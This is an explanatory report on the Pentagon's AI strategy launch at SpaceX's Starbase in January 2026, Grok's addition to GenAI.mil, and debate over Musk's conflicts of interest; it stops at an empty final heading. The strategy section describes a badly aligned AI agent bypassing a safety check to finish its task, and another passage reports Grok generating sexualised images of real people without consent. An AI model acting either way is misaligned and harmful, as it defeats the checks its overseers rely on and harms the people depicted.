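# Elon Musk's ties to the Pentagon and the launch of its AI strategy at SpaceX's Starbase, January 2026

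## The launch at Starbase on 12 January 2026

On 12 January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, launched the Pentagon's artificial intelligence (AI) strategy in a speech at Starbase, SpaceX's rocket factory and launch site near Brownsville, Texas. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, introduced him. Hegseth announced that Grok, the AI model and chatbot made by another Musk company, xAI, would be added to the platform that military staff use to access commercial AI. Three days earlier the US Space Force had announced $739 million in launch orders for SpaceX. The Trump administration also calls the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) the Department of War, so official documents give Hegseth's title as secretary of war.

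Musk founded SpaceX, which launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network, in 2002. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reports that US agencies supplied a fifth of the company's 2025 revenue of about $18.7 billion, and that SpaceX flew 11 of that year's 12 medium- and heavy-lift missions for the national security launch programme. The revenue figure includes xAI and the social network X, so the government's share of the rocket and satellite business alone was probably higher. SpaceX raised about $75 billion when it listed its shares on 12 June 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). Its prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), puts Musk's share of the votes after the listing at about 82 percent.

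xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, was still a separate company on the day of the speech. SpaceX bought it three weeks later, on 2 February, in a deal that put the value of the combined firm at $1.25 trillion, as Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reported. In January, then, the host of the event and the maker of Grok had the same chief executive, and since February they have been one company.

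### The visit

Hegseth gave the speech during his Arsenal of Freedom tour, a series of visits to defence contractors. The tour's first phase began on 5 January and lasted seven and a half weeks, according to Air University. Its name plays on the "Arsenal of Democracy", the American industrial mobilisation of the Second World War. *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth to Travel to Brownsville and Fort Worth*, a Department of War notice issued the day before the speech, described it as his third major one in office and said he would give it "alongside" Musk. Hegseth also visited a Lockheed Martin plant in Fort Worth on the day of the speech.

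The Pentagon's video record, *Hegseth Speaks During Arsenal of Freedom Stop at SpaceX Facility* (Howe, 2026), dates the speech to 12 January 2026 and gives its length as 45 minutes. Some reports give the date as 13 January. The speech was scheduled for about 6:40 p.m. in Texas, when it was already 13 January in London. The caption of an official photograph, *SW Arsenal of Freedom Tour* (Kubitza, 2026), mistakenly gives the date as 12 January 2025.

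Starbase is a city as well as a factory. It includes the former Boca Chica Village, a small beach community where most residents now work for SpaceX (Garcia, 2026, *Brownsville lands $3.2B AI drone tech company*). Most of the audience worked for the company. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site reporting from Starbase, counted hundreds of workers. It also said that both Texas senators, John Cornyn and Ted Cruz, accompanied Hegseth on the Texas trip, and the local radio station KURV reported that Cornyn was at Starbase. Hegseth acknowledged several members of Congress from the stage.

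The Department of War's official transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, opens with Musk welcoming Hegseth and "much of the senior leadership of the Pentagon", who had just toured the factory with him. Musk said the tour showed how much large-scale manufacturing mattered to American strength. He said SpaceX's purpose was to "make Star Trek real", with big ships carrying people to the moon, other planets and eventually other stars, and suggested that this was what the public imagined when it thought of the Space Force. He did not mention Grok, xAI or any contract. Hegseth repeated the Star Trek line, thanked Musk for hosting, and said he "could not think of a more fitting venue".

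### What Hegseth announced

Most of the speech was about speed. Hegseth argued that the defence industry had shrunk since the Cold War to a handful of large contractors, that the Pentagon had piled committees on top of them, and that new companies could hardly get in. He presented SpaceX as the opposite of the slow Pentagon, and said the company had once had to sue the department for the chance to compete. He credited the "new playbook" to Musk, whose method he summarised as "question every requirement, delete the dumb ones and accelerate like hell".

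Hegseth first announced that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, would be the Pentagon's "single chief technology officer", with the authority to set technical direction and make decisions. Hegseth presented this as the use of a role that Congress had already written into law, but he added a good deal to it in the rest of the speech. A "barrier removal SWAT team" in Michael's office could waive any requirement not imposed by statute. Offices that refused a request for data would have to answer to Michael within seven days. Hegseth also abolished three coordinating bodies (the Defense Innovation Steering Group, the Defense Innovation Working Group and the CTO Council) and replaced them with a group that Michael convenes.

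Hegseth then said that Grok would join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for commercial AI models, and "go live later this month". The site had opened on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Gemini, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). About three million military and civilian staff have access to it for unclassified work, including sensitive work. Hegseth added that the world's leading models would "very soon" be on every network in the department, including classified ones.

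The Pentagon had already signed an agreement with xAI in December, which it made public in the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. Grok was due on GenAI.mil in January but arrived seven months late, on 31 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). According to the Department of War, 1.7 million people had used the site by then, so the "three million users" whom Hegseth credited to Google in January were people with access, many of whom had never logged in.

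After Grok, Hegseth announced the AI strategy and then named Cameron Stanley, who would carry out much of it, as chief digital and artificial intelligence officer. The officer heads the office that runs the Pentagon's AI programmes. Stanley is an Air Force veteran who had recently been working in the private sector, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Hegseth said many of his new team had left companies such as Amazon's cloud business, Palantir and Meta.

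The last of the main appointments went to Owen West, a former Marine, who would lead the Defense Innovation Unit from March. The unit helps the armed forces buy technology that companies have already developed. West had run the Pentagon branch of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Musk led in 2025. Hegseth credited that branch with saving "tens of billions of dollars" but gave no breakdown.

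Two passing remarks by Hegseth bear more directly on Musk's position than any of the appointments. He named SpaceX, along with Google, Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, among the companies that would work with the Pentagon on computing power for AI. He also named Musk first when he praised people from business who were "already in government", although Musk's government post had ended more than seven months earlier. Hegseth may have been speaking loosely, since he was paying little attention to tense and the same list included Michael, who does hold office.

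### The AI strategy

The strategy is a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), which Hegseth signed on 9 January, three days before he presented it. It was one of three he issued that day on AI, data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). It centres on seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. Three concern combat. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to striking a target. Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical knowledge about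 foreign weapons into American weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant is meant to make deterrence more active, though the memorandum is vague about how. The other two, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, are for the whole workforce, and the latter would automate office work. The memorandum names no AI company. Gemini and Grok appear only in the Department of War's press release of 12 January, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, as examples of what GenAI.mil offers.

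The rest of the memorandum is about removing whatever slows these projects down. Hegseth orders his staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war", to open their data to AI developers, and to expect a budget review of any exercise that makes no real use of AI. In the memorandum's most quoted sentence, he writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment is the degree to which a system does what its makers and users intend. A badly aligned agent might, for instance, bypass a safety check that kept it from completing its task. Hegseth does not define the word or offer any evidence for the comparison. In the speech he repeated the point straight after complaining about "staffing and committee cycles", so it is just possible that he meant agreement between departments. The technical sense is much more likely in a document about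 AI models, and read that way, the sentence is an instruction to accept some misbehaviour from AI systems in order to move faster.

### Musk's standing with the administration

Musk's presence on the stage would have been surprising six months earlier. He had led DOGE as a special government employee, a temporary federal worker who may serve at most 130 days in a year under lighter ethics rules, and he left when that limit expired on 30 May 2025, as Time reported. Within days he and President Trump were quarrelling in public over the president's tax and spending bill, which Musk thought undid DOGE's work on the deficit, according to Fortune (2025). Musk then announced a third party, and Vice President JD Vance made calls to contain the damage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Trump and Musk met in public in September at the memorial service for the activist Charlie Kirk, which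 Ma (2025), in *'For Charlie'*, treated as a reunion. They had dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, on the first Saturday of January, which the Washington Examiner's *Trump and Musk dine together at Mar-a-Lago as feud seemingly ends* took as a sign that the feud was over. The Starbase visit came nine days later, and Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026) described it as "fresh evidence" that Musk was back in favour.

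### The dispute

The Pentagon presented SpaceX as an example to the rest of the industry, a fast manufacturer that bureaucracy had held back, and its site as a natural place to announce a policy about speed. Critics saw the government lending its authority to a contractor whose owner had financed the president's campaign, worked in his administration and stood to gain from what Hegseth announced. They saw a conflict of interest, or at least the appearance of one, which would lead a reasonable observer to doubt an official's impartiality whether or not anyone broke the law.

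The timing gave them material. Grok had drawn a worldwide outcry only days before, because it was generating sexualised images of real people without their consent, as Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) noted. The launch orders were just as fresh. The local television station's report, KRGV's *Hegseth calls for use of AI in defense department during Starbase visit* (2026), mentioned them in its account of the speech, and a headline soon made the link explicit: IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract* (2026). Two events in one week need not have anything to do with each other, however, and an appearance of favour can have an ordinary explanation. How much of either case survives depends on five questions of fact:

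1. Did the visit give SpaceX something that other contractors on the tour did not get, or amount to an official endorsement of Musk's products?
2. Was the $739 million in launch orders connected to the visit?
3. How did the Pentagon come to choose xAI for its networks, and did xAI meet the same tests as its rivals?
4. What part did a senior official who held shares in xAI play in the Pentagon's dealings with the company?
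5. Did Musk himself influence Pentagon decisions, in office or after he left it?

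## The Pentagon's case for launching at SpaceX

Hegseth's case for launching at Starbase is that people at the SpaceX factory already work the way the AI strategy would have the Pentagon work. He argues that mergers after the Cold War left the Pentagon dependent on a few large defence contractors, which delivered late and charged too much. SpaceX, by his account, entered the market by building rockets quickly and learning from the ones that failed.

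### The "Last Supper"

Hegseth blamed the mergers on a dinner, "now infamously known as the Last Supper". In the autumn of 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin invited 20 to 25 heads of defence companies to dinner at the Pentagon. After the meal his deputy, William Perry, who later became secretary, showed them a chart of how many suppliers the Pentagon could afford to keep as its budget shrank. It could afford only one in seven of the sixteen categories of equipment. Norman Augustine, who then ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta and gave the dinner its name, told this story in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023) and recalled that Perry left it to the companies to arrange any mergers. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) notes that the Pentagon did offer to pay part of the cost of restructuring.

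According to Augustine, nearly 70 percent of aerospace companies merged into others within three years. His own firm became part of Lockheed Martin, which combined all or parts of about 17 organisations. Masoud (2026), in *SpaceX and the Evolving Defense-Industrial Problem*, reports that the number of major prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the government, fell from 51 in the 1990s to five today. Those five received about 30 percent of the Pentagon's contract spending in the 2022 financial year, and at least one of them was a prime contractor on 58 of the 78 major weapon systems in the 2024 budget. Perry came to regret the result and called it an "unnecessary, undesirable consolidation", according to an old press report that the blog Rose Covered Glasses (2025) reposted.

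Hegseth said the mergers had led to "soaring costs, sluggish delivery and stagnant innovation". He complained of waiting a decade for a system that then cost ten times what it should, but gave no example. The most likely one is the F-35 fighter, which he had praised at Lockheed's factory earlier that day. Masoud cites government auditors who found that fewer of the aircraft were fit to fly while the projected cost of keeping the fleet running rose from $1.1 trillion in 2018 to about $1.58 trillion in 2023, a large increase but far short of tenfold.

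Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, puts more of the blame on how the Pentagon buys. Under a "cost-plus" contract, the government covers a company's costs and adds a fee, so the company has little reason to keep costs down. At the Hudson Institute think tank's event *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), Michael said he wanted fixed prices and firm delivery dates instead. He cited recent deals for cruise missiles at under $500,000 each, about a quarter of the usual price. The manufacturers pay for development themselves and may earn a margin of 30 percent, twice what he said they would get under cost-plus. Deliveries are due to begin in 2027, so the savings are still a forecast.

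Nobody seriously disputes that the industry is concentrated, but Mullins, a former adviser to the deputy secretary of defense, disputes the dinner's role in making it so. She argues that the dinner may have sped up the mergers but that falling budgets and foreign competition were already forcing companies together. Many of them had also come to depend on military orders during the 1980s build-up. Between 1977 and 1985, the number of industries that sold at least a tenth of their output to the military, directly or indirectly, rose from 21 to 45. Martin Marietta agreed to buy General Electric's aerospace division in November 1992, almost a year before the dinner.

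Mullins thinks that misreading this history leads to the wrong reforms. In her view, the Pentagon's deeper problem is that it has lost much of its ability to buy well, in a market that newcomers would find hard to enter anyway. If she is right, abolishing committees and waiving rules may remove some delays but will not supply the skilled buyers the Pentagon lacks.

### Musk's "algorithm"

Hegseth borrowed his proposed solution from Musk. The "algorithm" he described from the stage is a routine for engineers. They first ask whether each requirement needs to exist, then delete the ones that do not, and only then try to go faster, to avoid speeding up steps that nobody needs.

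Much of the speech follows the same order. The abolished councils and the "barrier removal" team belong to the first two steps, as does an earlier reform he mentioned, which ended the process the armed forces used to draw up formal requirements for new weapons. Michael joked to Hudson Institute that this process produced an aircraft that had to land on water, sail for a while, fire a missile and drive over land, because everyone had added something to the list. He said the Pentagon now sends companies a two-page description of a problem, such as how to bring down drones, and asks for solutions.

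Most of the AI strategy is about the third step, speed. Hegseth gave the Pentagon's AI office 30 days to define measures of how fast each of the seven projects puts AI into use. Michael had argued for moving faster before he took office. Fortune quoted him as saying that the Pentagon reduced risk "to its smallest possible component", even if that meant moving slowly.

Hegseth drew on Musk's time in government as well as on SpaceX. He told Musk that the projects would face "a familiar question", "what have you accomplished this week?", which recalled the weekly emails that federal workers had to answer during the DOGE period. He also promised to clear away bureaucracy "Elon style, preferably with a chainsaw". The way SpaceX builds rockets does not obviously support either idea, since cutting a government department is a different job from designing an engine.

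Hegseth linked the strategy to the venue most clearly when he spoke about failure. He announced quarterly combat experiments in which units would learn from failure, "which is exactly what this place does". He said the Pentagon had never accepted failure and so had never learned. People inside the Pentagon had held SpaceX up as a model before this administration. Preston Dunlap, the Air Force's chief architect, recommended the company's approach in his 2022 resignation memo, Task & Purpose reported. Dunlap said that working "just like SpaceX" had let him achieve several firsts for the department in under two years.

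The comparison works better for experiments than for equipment that people already rely on. SpaceX could accept losing a test rocket, but its Falcon 9 had to complete at least three successful flights before the Air Force would trust it with a military satellite. Los Angeles Air Force Base's *SpaceX Falcon 9 v1.1 Flights Deemed Successful* (2014) describes those flights as only one part of the approval. A company that learns from failure also has to test a great deal, yet Hegseth listed "test and evaluation" among the barriers he wanted to remove. He may have meant slow paperwork around the tests, but he did not say so.

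A routine that begins by deleting requirements depends on somebody knowing which ones are "dumb". Joe Kochan, who runs a consortium of companies that develop wireless technology for the Pentagon, gave the Hudson Institute audience an example of the difficulty. He had heard of a military unit that strapped a Starlink terminal, a SpaceX product, to the top of a vehicle to get its mission done. This solved the unit's problem quickly but bypassed the military's cybersecurity. Kochan wanted the rules to catch up with what units need, but he did not suggest ignoring them.

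Some outside commentators still welcomed the speech. CDR Salamander, who writes about the US Navy under a pen name, answered "Amen" in *Hegseth at Starbase* to the passage on committees that never decide. But the speech reminded him of Donald Rumsfeld, defense secretary under George W. Bush, who also promised to transform how the Pentagon bought weapons. In his view, the Navy's surface fleet lost a generation to the failures that followed. He had himself served on a "Barrier Removal Team" in the mid-2000s. He thinks a founder's mindset can help, but that shortages of steel, factories and skilled workers will slow the Pentagon down however it is organised.

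### The 2014 lawsuit

Hegseth argued that the old system shut out newcomers, citing SpaceX and Palantir, a data-analysis company, which he said "had to sue" the department "just to get a shot at competing". The SpaceX case concerned military satellite launches. United Launch Alliance (ULA) had held a monopoly on them since 2006, according to Physics Today's *SpaceX receives certification for US military satellite launches* (2015). ULA was itself a product of consolidation between its owners, Boeing and Lockheed, which had previously competed for the same launches.

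In 2013 the Air Force ordered 36 rocket cores, the main sections of its launch vehicles, from ULA in a single purchase without inviting other bids. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Settles Charges Against the US Air Force* (2015) valued the order at $11 billion over five years. The Air Force had planned to open 14 more launches to competition, but then proposed halving that number. SpaceX sued in April 2014. SpacePolicyOnline's *SpaceX Drops Lawsuit Against Air Force* reported that Musk said ULA's launches were "four times as expensive" as his own.

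ULA had a respectable answer. In a statement that month, ULA (2014) cited 81 consecutive launches without a failure and a Pentagon report that credited the bulk order with saving more than $4 billion against the budget. SpaceX was not yet qualified. In June 2013 it had signed an agreement with the Air Force that set out what its rocket had to do, and the Air Force did not confirm until July 2014 that SpaceX had made the three successful flights.

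That same month the judge sent the two sides to mediation under John Ashcroft, a former attorney general. They settled in January 2015. According to the joint statement in SpaceRef's *United States and SpaceX Agree to Settlement*, the Air Force agreed to work with SpaceX to finish the approval efficiently and said it had increased the number of launches open to competition. SpaceX dropped its claim, and ULA kept the order. Defense One (2015) judged that the suit had failed to reopen the contract but had probably made it easier for SpaceX to enter the market. The Air Force approved the Falcon 9 that May, giving SpaceX "the right to compete" (Fortune, 2015).

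Hegseth's version is broadly fair. The Air Force committed to years of launches from the only approved supplier while SpaceX, which promised much lower prices, was seeking approval. But the Air Force had not refused to consider SpaceX, since the approval process was already under way ten months before SpaceX sued. SpaceX also won its chance to compete through the courts and the Air Force's own procedures, more than a decade before Hegseth spoke, so the case is better evidence about the Pentagon in 2014 than about the Pentagon he runs.

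Michael has stretched the story further. GovConWire's *Emil Michael & Michael Duffey Want to Move Pentagon's Tech Incubation* (2026) reports him as saying that Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, also had to sue for its first contracts a decade ago, though the company was founded only in 2017. Acquisition Talk's *Did SpaceX and Palantir transform government contracting?* (2021) disputes the popular belief that the two companies' suits forced the Pentagon to change how it buys, and finds it "almost laughable" to credit them with making the Air Force look for the best product at the lowest cost. Hegseth did not claim that the suits had changed Pentagon buying.

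### Challenger or incumbent

By the time Hegseth told this story, SpaceX had taken over much of ULA's old position. In April 2025 it won $5.9 billion of launch work running to 2029, a figure House Oversight Democrats (2025) cited in a letter about Musk's conflicts of interest. Praising SpaceX as a challenger may help entrench it.

Masoud, a student fellow at Georgetown's law school, develops this objection most fully. He accepts that SpaceX is innovative and that the Pentagon has often lacked its speed. But he sees in it "a new version of defense-industrial concentration", caused by one company's growth rather than by mergers. The state relies on rockets and satellites that it does not own and could not quickly replace, and because Musk controls the shareholder votes, other investors have little power to discipline management. On this view, Hegseth correctly described the danger of depending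 on a few suppliers, but then presented SpaceX as the remedy even though the Pentagon depends on it more heavily every year.

Supporters can reply that how a company wins its position matters. ULA received its 2013 order without a contest, whereas SpaceX had to win its place against rivals. In April 2025, the Space Force gave launch contracts to ULA and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, in the same round as SpaceX. *'It's not just the door kickers,' Hegseth says on tour* (Olay, 2026) reports that Hegseth told Lockheed's workers on the day of the Starbase speech that he did not care whose name was on a missile or a plane, as long as every company competed "on a level playing field".

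Michael's answer is to bring in more challengers. "My job is to create five more companies," he said in Sourcery's *Inside DoW w/ Emil Michael*, meaning in addition to Palantir, SpaceX and Anduril. He still wants the old contractors for stealth fighters and other systems that require long experience and a lot of capital. Newcomers are entering the market. Fortune (2026) reports that the Air Force chose Anduril over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman in 2024 to help develop its drone aircraft. Saronic, which makes uncrewed boats, grew from about 25 employees to 1,700 in three years.

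These examples rebut the charge that the Pentagon has merely replaced one closed circle of suppliers with another. They are much weaker evidence of competition in launch, because neither Anduril nor Saronic competes with SpaceX to put military satellites into orbit. Michael says the Pentagon should never again rely on one supplier of AI models and will "always have two to three", which is a useful standard for launch too. The Pentagon has three launch companies under contract, but SpaceX flew nearly all of its missions in 2025.

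## The critics' case on Musk's ties

Critics of the Starbase launch objected mostly to Grok and to Musk. Critics and reporters often combined the two objections, because Musk controlled the venue, the rockets and the chatbot. Not all critics rejected Hegseth's account of the defence industry. Naughton (2026), in *Guess who the US military just recruited*, a column for the British newspaper The Observer, called Hegseth's speech "surprisingly compelling" and agreed that a handful of bloated contractors had milked the government for decades.

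### The first week

Most of that week's named critics objected to Grok itself. The day after the speech, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog group, called Grok's use at the Pentagon "a national security disgrace" in a statement titled *Grok's Record of Sexual Exploitation and Ongoing International Investigations Should Disqualify It*. He objected because Grok had repeatedly produced sexualised images of women and children. He did not mention the launch orders or Musk's donations, and his objection would still apply if xAI's owner had no interest in politics.

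Common Dreams, a progressive news site, came closer to alleging favour. It said Hegseth's embrace of Musk "hardly comes as a surprise", given Musk's work at DOGE and the $290 million he had spent supporting Trump's 2024 campaign, but most of the article was about Grok's output. The commentator David Pakman wrote of a "renewed political love affair" between Hegseth and Musk, but his main worries in *Elon Musk's AI technology will now be used in the Pentagon* were also about other matters, security and competence.

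Only a few writers mentioned the launch orders. On the day of the speech, Zaino (2026), in *Arsenal of Freedom or Indebtedness*, mentioned the visit alongside the $739 million award and another of $714 million from the previous October. She objected that the president wanted a 50 percent budget increase for a department that had just failed its eighth audit in a row. She did not say that anyone had steered launches to SpaceX. IBTimes UK reported that the timing had "raised eyebrows" but named nobody who had objected.

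Six Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth four weeks later about his "recent announcement at SpaceX" (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). They asked how the Pentagon would guard against antisemitic and sexual content, how it would protect service members' data, and whether it had compared Grok with other models before the speech. They did not allege favouritism, and only one question concerned Musk's business interests. SpaceX had bought xAI the week before the letter, and the senators asked whether a company that already sold to the Pentagon might now see what military staff typed into Grok.

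Accusations of favouritism toward Musk come mainly from people who had been writing about him since 2025 or who began making them months after the speech.

### Four charges

The charge that the launch orders were a favour has the least support. Zaino and IBTimes UK hinted at it by pointing to the timing, and neither Senator Elizabeth Warren nor Public Citizen appears to have made it outright. For it to be true, someone with power over the orders must have changed them to benefit Musk, giving SpaceX launches that a competitor would have won, or giving it launches sooner or at a better price. A milder version is that officials timed the announcement to suit the visit, which would have given SpaceX publicity but no money.

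Warren has done most to press the charge that the Pentagon chose xAI because of who owns it. Public Citizen took it up later, when it filed Freedom of Information Act requests for records of how the government had approved Grok. Branch now spoke of "Trump cronyism at its worst" and of a product embraced "to reward political fealty". The charge is true only if the Pentagon would have turned away a company with the same product and record but a different owner. An instruction from above to include xAI would be strong evidence of this. Evidence that xAI skipped a test its rivals had to pass would be weaker, and Grok's faults alone would prove very little, since officials may also choose a poor product because they are in a hurry. Public Citizen sent its requests to the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, and to the White House budget office, so the answers may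 not reveal much about the Pentagon's own reasons.

Some commentators on the speech accused Hegseth of promoting a donor's products. Gizmodo interpreted his remarks as praise for Grok, and reported that he had suggested its access to posts on X would give the Pentagon especially good data. The charge would be justified if Hegseth used his office to recommend Musk's products beyond what he needed to say to announce a policy, even if there was no hidden bargain. His exact words therefore matter. In the line Gizmodo quoted, about refusing AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", he named no product, and he presented Grok as an addition to Google's Gemini.

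The oldest charge is that Musk helps shape decisions from which he profits. William Hartung, who studies military spending at the Quincy Institute, a think tank, made it in spring 2025 in The Intercept's *DOGE's Pentagon Budget Cuts Don't Touch Elon Musk's SpaceX*. Hegseth had just announced the cancellation of $580 million in contracts and grants, none of them SpaceX's, and met Musk privately the next day. Hartung saw an "inherent conflict of interest" in letting a major contractor review the Pentagon's budget, and expected Musk's advice to move money towards newer military technology companies like his own. Danielle Brian, who led the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, similarly objected that Musk stood to make billions from the agencies he had power over. Beavers and Tanglis found in Public Citizen's *Duplicitous Oligarch Grifting Endlessly* that he had a conflict of interest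 at more than 70 percent of the agencies DOGE had targeted. House Oversight Democrats calculated that his companies had received at least $9.5 billion in direct contract funds from the Pentagon.

These figures show that Musk had a great deal at stake. To support the charge, critics must also show that he took part in a particular decision, or changed it through his advice, and that his companies stood to gain from it. Neither the Pentagon nor SpaceX told The Intercept whether he and Hegseth had discussed his companies. In February 2025 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that Musk had obeyed the law and would "excuse himself" if he came across a conflict (Fortune, 2025). This left Musk to decide when he had a conflict.

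Musk's position changed when he left the government in May 2025. Federal law restricts officials from taking part in matters that affect their own finances, but a private businessman may generally argue for his own interests. Critics revived the conflict-of-interest charge in October 2026, when Hegseth gave Musk a role in Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) reported that SpaceX could benefit from the study's recommendations. The New York Times wrote of "a raft of potential new conflicts of interest", quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk and His Conflicts of Interest Are Back* (2026).

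In December 2026, the Republican congressmen Brian Fitzpatrick and Mike Turner also questioned whether critical military capabilities should depend so heavily on one private company, according to *Elon Musk's influence over military operations faces renewed Republican scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026). They are more concerned about who controls SpaceX's satellites than about who profits from them.

Each of the critics' charges needs its own evidence, because one can be true when another is false. SpaceX may have earned every launch contract it won, even if Hegseth gave Musk free advertising. Choosing xAI fairly would not make Musk a suitable person to review the budget that pays SpaceX.

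### Warren's three letters

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees the Pentagon, wrote to Hegseth on 28 May 2025 about competition in general. She asked him to explain by 11 June how the Pentagon would avoid dependence on a single AI supplier, protect government data and keep the market open. According to *Warren Questions Hegseth on DoD AI Contracting, Pushes for Competition* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), the White House had issued guidance to federal agencies on the same problem but had exempted national security systems. Warren and Eric Schmitt, a Republican senator, had proposed a bill that would cover those systems.

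PYMNTS, a business news site, noted that the letter did not name Grok or its competitors. Reuters linked the letter to Musk in *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting*, where Taylor and Ulmer also cited the agency's report that Musk's DOGE team was expanding its use of Grok inside the government, possibly in breach of conflict-of-interest law.

Warren's next letter, on 10 September 2025, centred on Musk. In July the Pentagon had announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Warren questioned whether Musk had received "inappropriate or undue consideration", citing a former Pentagon contracting official who had said that xAI's award "came out of nowhere" after the Pentagon had spent months considering other companies. *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), which carries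 an extract from The Verge, adds that, according to the reports she cited, nobody had considered xAI before March 2025, when Musk was in the government.

Warren also argued that information could give Musk an unfair advantage. His government job had given him access to sensitive contracting and personnel data, and she saw no sign that the contract limited his use of Pentagon data, including data about his competitors. She asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he held his post, whether DOGE had reviewed it, what work xAI would do, how the Pentagon would use Grok and who would be accountable for any failures (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract*, 2025). She set a deadline of 24 September for answers.

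She called the xAI contract "uniquely troubling", and her press secretary confirmed that she had not written to Hegseth about the other three companies, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*. Her focus on xAI is understandable, since its owner had only just left the government. But comparing all four awards would best test her suspicion, and she did ask how xAI's terms differed from the others.

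The third letter, dated 15 March 2026, followed an agreement to let Grok into classified systems. Warren (2026) devoted most of it to security, including warnings about Grok that she attributed to two federal agencies. She repeated that xAI had lacked the track record that usually leads to such contracts, but did not mention the Starbase speech, the launch orders or Musk's donations. Of her ten questions, the most relevant to favouritism was a request for all records of the Pentagon's communications with Musk, or anyone acting for him, about the agreement, including emails, text messages and meeting notes. She also asked for the agreement and details of any testing, all by 30 March. The accompanying press release, *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), mentioned her earlier concern that Musk was "improperly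 benefitting from his time in government".

No reply to any of the three letters appears to be public. When DefenseScoop asked about the September one, a Pentagon spokesperson would only say that the department "responds directly to the author". Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site, reported that the chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, defended the work with xAI in March. On 6 July Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again and complained of a "continued refusal to provide Congress or the public with answers" about AI contracts. The earlier request she cited was a separate letter of 23 March, so her complaint does not prove that the Pentagon ignored the other three, but it does make a full private answer to them unlikely.

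But the Pentagon's silence is poor evidence of favouritism. By July Warren was asking about the contracts of eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and complaining that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about any of them.

### Musk's election spending

Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 election and far more on the 2026 midterms. *'I've done enough'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times estimate, published shortly before the November 2026 vote, that put his midterm donations at $474 million, based on filings with the Federal Election Commission and the states. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) reports a later Bloomberg total of $486 million given to super PACs, political committees that may raise unlimited sums. That total includes $41 million from the final days of the campaign.

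*Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (Colvin, 2026) reports that Musk gave $276 million between July and early October, of which the largest known share, $158 million, went to the Senate Leadership Fund and $76 million went to his own America PAC. The Senate Leadership Fund is the main super PAC supporting Republican Senate candidates, and America PAC ran a large operation to get voters to the polls. Musk had said in May 2025 that he planned to spend less on politics.

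Critics infer that Musk gets something in return for his money. Stephen Semler of the Center for International Policy, a think tank, told The Intercept that investors valued SpaceX so highly partly because they expected "a payoff of some sort" for Musk's help in electing Trump. Semler is describing investors' expectations, which could be wrong. Branch's remark about political fealty concerns the government's motive, which is harder to establish.

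The dates complicate both versions. *How Elon Musk Learned to Love Political Spending Again* (de Guzman, 2026) put Musk's midterm spending at about $366 million by mid-October. Of that, $276 million had come since July, more than five months after the Starbase speech, and some of the remaining $90 million may also have come after it. The later spending could have been a thank-you, or a payment that officials expected, but critics have offered no evidence of either, and Musk may simply have wanted the Republicans to keep Congress.

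Only the 2024 money clearly came early enough to have earned Musk a favour in January 2026, and he quarrelled with Trump in between. The Pentagon announced its first agreement with xAI in July 2025, soon after the two men fell out in public, which makes a reward for loyalty seem less likely. But officials had apparently begun considering the company in March, when Musk was still close to the president.

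SpaceX's record also fits the payoff theory poorly. The Intercept reported that Musk's companies won at least $6.3 billion in federal and local government deals in 2024, their highest annual total until then, while Joe Biden was president and Musk was spending heavily to elect Donald Trump. xAI had no comparable history with the Pentagon before Trump returned to office, so the case for a payoff from Musk's donations is stronger for xAI than for SpaceX.

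### The argument from appearances

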